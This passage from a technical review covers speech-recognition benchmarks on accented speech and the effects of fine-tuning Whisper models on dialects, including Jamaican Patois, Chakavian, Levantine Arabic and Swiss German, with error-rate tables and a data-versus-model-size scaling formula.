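Two other benchmarks support this. *GigaSpeechBench* (2026) collected ten new hours of speech for each of six accents, including Scottish, Indian and Filipino, and found that recent models still did substantially worse on them than on standard English. In *AfriSpeech-MultiBench* (2025), large speech-language models did only slightly better in some domains than recognisers half their size, and did worse on conversations.

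### Fine-tuning word recognisers on dialect speech

Further training on dialect recordings can improve a word recogniser dramatically. *TRIDENT* (2025), which describes a system for Caribbean emergency calls, cites work by Madden and colleagues on Jamaican Patois. They collected 42.6 hours of speech. Whisper Large had a WER of 89% without further training, while the smaller Whisper Medium reached 30% after it. They also fitted a formula to their results:

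WER = 158.06 · M^(−0.255) · D^(−0.269)

*TRIDENT* concludes that increasing the amount of training data (D) helps more than increasing the size of the model (M). But the difference is slight, since doubling the data lowers the word error rate by 17% and doubling the model size lowers it by 16%.

Some of the improvement from fine-tuning is specific to the speakers in the training data. *Mići Princ* (2026) fine-tuned Whisper on recordings in Chakavian, a Croatian dialect. This removed 63% of the word errors for two speakers in the training data. For two new speakers, it removed 45% and 40%, which is still a large gain.

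Sapirstein and colleagues' results suggest that the source of the recordings can matter as much as the dialect. They compared Whisper large v3 with BYZÖ-Whisper, a version fine-tuned on eight Arabic dialects. Its training data included part of Casablanca, a collection of television dialogue, and some of the test recordings came from another part of the same collection. The table shows the share of each test set's words that came from Casablanca.

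| Variety | Words from Casablanca | WER before → after | Character error rate before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rural Palestinian | 100% | 45.4% → 20.3% | 32.0% → 5.9% |
| Jordanian | 46% | 39.5% → 34.4% | 18.2% → 10.3% |
| Urban Palestinian | 8% | 29.5% → 39.2% | 10.9% → 11.4% |
| Lebanese | 0% | 45.7% → 50.2% | 24.0% → 16.3% |
| Syrian | 0% | 36.9% → 45.8% | 18.9% → 15.5% |

WER fell only for the two varieties with a large share of Casablanca recordings. The model may have learned the acoustics and spelling conventions of that collection as well as the dialects. Character error rates fell for four of the five varieties, so some of the additional word errors are probably words that were almost right. Levantine Arabic has no standard spelling, and one different letter makes a whole word count as wrong.

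Fine-tuning on one dialect can also harm recognition of others and of the standard variety. *A Multi-Dialectal Dataset for German Dialect ASR and Dialect-to-Standard Speech Translation* (2025) found that Whisper's transcripts of dialect speech were nearly always closer to Standard German than to what the speakers had said. Fine-tuning on Swiss German made results worse for nearly all the other dialects and in every comparison with Standard German text. The exception was Swabian, a close relative of Swiss German, whose word error rate fell by one point and character error rate by six.

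Fine-tuning can also cost a model more general abilities, such as recognizing silence. In *Subtitle-Aligned Fine-Tuning of Whisper for Swiss German ASR* (2026), early versions of the model began their transcripts with common phrases such as "Es ist" ("It is") before anyone had spoken. The training clips typically started with 0.04 seconds of silence, whereas the test clips averaged 1.92 seconds. The original Whisper gave silent audio a no-speech probability of over 90%, but fine-tuning reduced this to 8.8%. Cutting the initial silence to 0.3 seconds removed seven of eight such errors and lowered the WER from 30.5% to 27.3%.
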